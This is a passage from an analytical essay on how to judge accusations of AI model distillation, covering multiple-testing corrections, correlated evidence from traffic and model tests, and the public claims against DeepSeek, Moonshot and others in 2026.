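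An auditor who published only the most striking of many results could make it look convincing. In 400 independent tests of innocent models, the smallest p-value is about 0.0025 on average, which would be strong evidence if the auditor had run only that test.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Here it requires a p-value of at most

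0.05/400 = 0.000125.

The probability of any false accusation in the whole audit is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Rawat and colleagues correct for choosing the best of several teachers, but only for one suspect at a time, so forty innocent suspects could still produce two false accusations on average.

The correction means a shadow-model test needs many more shadow models. With m independent models, its p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so reaching 0.000125 takes at least 7,999 models, while Chen and Du used 50. The models also have to be comparable to the suspect, so testing 40 suspects built from different base models might take many more.

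An auditor who only wants to decide which models to investigate further can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995), which limits the expected share of accusations that are false instead of the chance of making any false accusation. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.000125, then counts the k tests with the smallest p-values as positive. If ten of the 400 tests involve real students that outrank every shadow model, a p-value of 0.00125 is enough for each, which takes 799 independent shadow models. The usual guarantee holds only if the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain ways. For a public accusation against a named company, the Bonferroni standard seems more appropriate.

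Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong. The false positive rate measured with an unfamiliar teacher was five in 19. At that rate, an audit of 40 innocent models would flag about ten as distilled.

### Combining traffic with a test of the model

Evidence from both places can be much stronger than evidence from one. If the two results are independent, the auditor can multiply their likelihood ratios:

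final odds = initial odds × traffic ratio × model ratio.

The two tests' results have to be independent among innocent companies as well as among guilty ones, and often won't be. Suppose one company in 100 has trained a model on outputs it collected without permission, and a traffic test and a model test each detect 90% of these companies. One in ten innocent companies specializes in programming models. These specialists send the teacher thousands of programming questions to compare it with their own models, which write code much like the teacher's because they learned from the same public code. Each test wrongly flags half of the specialists but only 1% of other innocent companies.

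Overall, each test flags 90% of guilty companies and 5.9% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. The same specialists tend to fail both tests, so about 2.5% of innocent companies are flagged by both, compared with 81% of guilty ones. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore about 32, and a company flagged by both tests has a 25% probability of being guilty. Multiplying the two separate ratios would give about 230 and a probability of 70%, because it ignores the overlap among innocent companies.

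To avoid this error, the auditor has to measure the second test's false positive rate among innocent companies that failed the first. That rate is about 43% here, so the second test adds a factor of 2.1 instead of 15.

Investigators can also create the same problem. If a provider notices that a new model resembles its own and then searches its logs for accounts that might belong to the developer, the resemblance has influenced which traffic it treats as evidence. A watermark with a key used only for the suspected accounts avoids much of this, because the key is random and doesn't depend on the company's specialty or the provider's suspicions.

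### What the accusers disclose

The public accusations against Chinese developers rest mainly on traffic and intelligence. Outsiders can check only small parts of them.

| Accuser | What it published | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Query counts, targeted skills, an approximate prompt, and the kinds of evidence behind each attribution | Whether the dates fit MiniMax's public product roadmap |
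| OpenAI, September 2026 | Dates, numbers of requests and users, and a general account of the method | Whether such a method could have worked |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six companies, with the models and skills that they allegedly targeted | Whether those models existed in the stated period |

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, observations from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the addresses, metadata or logs, give an error rate for the attributions, or report any test of the accused companies' models. Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this information, since logs contain private data and details would help copiers avoid detection. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence and publish its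 conclusions.

OpenAI describes the activity it found as "consistent with adversarial distillation", which is a weaker claim than saying that someone trained a model on the results. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI didn't say which models the campaign targeted, how often it succeeded, or how many of the 4,000 users had links to Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the Moonshot connection.

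Independent research supports one part of OpenAI's account, that the reported extraction was technically possible. Researchers found related weaknesses that exposed hidden reasoning at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI confirmed them. This work doesn't help identify who attempted the extraction.

The three companies' accusations can't be treated as independent evidence. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, and OpenAI passed its findings to the Frontier Model Forum and to government channels. If one company shared a mistaken attribution, the others could repeat it. Their agreement still has some value because each company can compare the shared indicators with its own traffic, but outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence is shared.

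### Dates that don't fit

The US agencies' advisory states that DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes two models that were not publicly available by mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025.

The original R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models, so those models can't have been a source for it. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then.

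Later versions could explain part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, V3.2 could have learned from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither version of R1 could have learned from either model. The stated period would still be wrong, because DeepSeek would have collected those outputs after mid-2025.

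The agencies may have combined records from a longer period under one heading. The central accusation could still be true in that case, but the possibility is a reason not to rely on the list for claims about which model learned from which. The list for Moonshot is also odd, because it includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model for anyone to download, so a developer can collect its outputs without an OpenAI account.

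### Denials and the case of Kimi K3

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and none of the six named in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment for *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Companies stay silent for many reasons, so this is poor evidence for or against distillation.

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, citing information held by the US government. Moonshot then denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

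Moonshot employee Randy Xian objected that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) made a similar argument about release dates.

The two-week window is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable 5's outputs, because training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in that time is implausible. The argument is much weaker against fine-tuning at the last stage, which can be quick. Fine-tuning s1 took 26 minutes, although K3 would take far longer. The argument also doesn't apply to the older Claude models that the agencies list among Moonshot's sources.

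The public evidence from K3's own outputs is suggestive at most. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, then analyzed many of K3's answers and found that it called itself Claude in a significant share of them. This is stronger evidence than one screenshot, but a model can also pick up the wrong name from web pages or third-party datasets.

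A stronger test may be possible because Moonshot promised to publish K3's full weights. An auditor could then compare K3 with an earlier Kimi model, using Claude's complete reasoning, which only Anthropic can supply, and comparable outputs from other candidate teachers.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) translates the ministry's reply of 9 September, which says that the claims have no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common practice that American companies also use. The ministry's July statement made the same two points, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The two points are compatible, but saying that distillation is common would excuse it without showing that it didn't happen.

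American developers train on Chinese models' outputs too. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 openly, whereas the American companies complain about people using closed models against their terms.

Outside analysts disagree too. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* treats the companies' disclosures as evidence of systematic campaigns. According to an analysis in Just Security, engineering alone clearly doesn't explain China's apparent efficiency gains. Both rely on what the companies reported, so they add interpretation but no independent observations.

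The experts Shen quotes call the accusations against Moonshot "political" and "reckless". They say the accusations lack justification, which is a fair complaint given the public evidence, and add that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Copyright is relevant to whether distillation should be called theft, but not to whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

Large-scale collection is the best supported of these claims, because several companies describe specific campaigns and can see their own traffic. Readers have to trust the companies more when they attribute campaigns to particular developers. There is much less public evidence that a named model learned from the collected outputs and improved because of them.

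### What a credible report of detection must state

Someone judging an accusation should expect a report to include the following:

- What the accuser claims happened, whether collection, training or both, with the exact versions of the teacher and suspect and the relevant dates.
- The null hypothesis, and which innocent models or customers the accuser used to represent it.
- The false positive rate and power, with their uncertainty, the number of independent cases behind them, and whether the rates apply to requests, accounts or models.
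- Every suspect and teacher tested, including those with negative results, and the correction for multiple tests.
- The prompts, settings and reference models, and how the result changes with other reasonable choices.
- The size of the effect, compared with innocent models and known students.
- The checks for public text, third-party datasets, common ancestors and several teachers.
- What links the accounts to the developer and the collected text to the model, and which pieces of evidence share a source.
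- Who paid for the work, and which data an independent auditor can examine.
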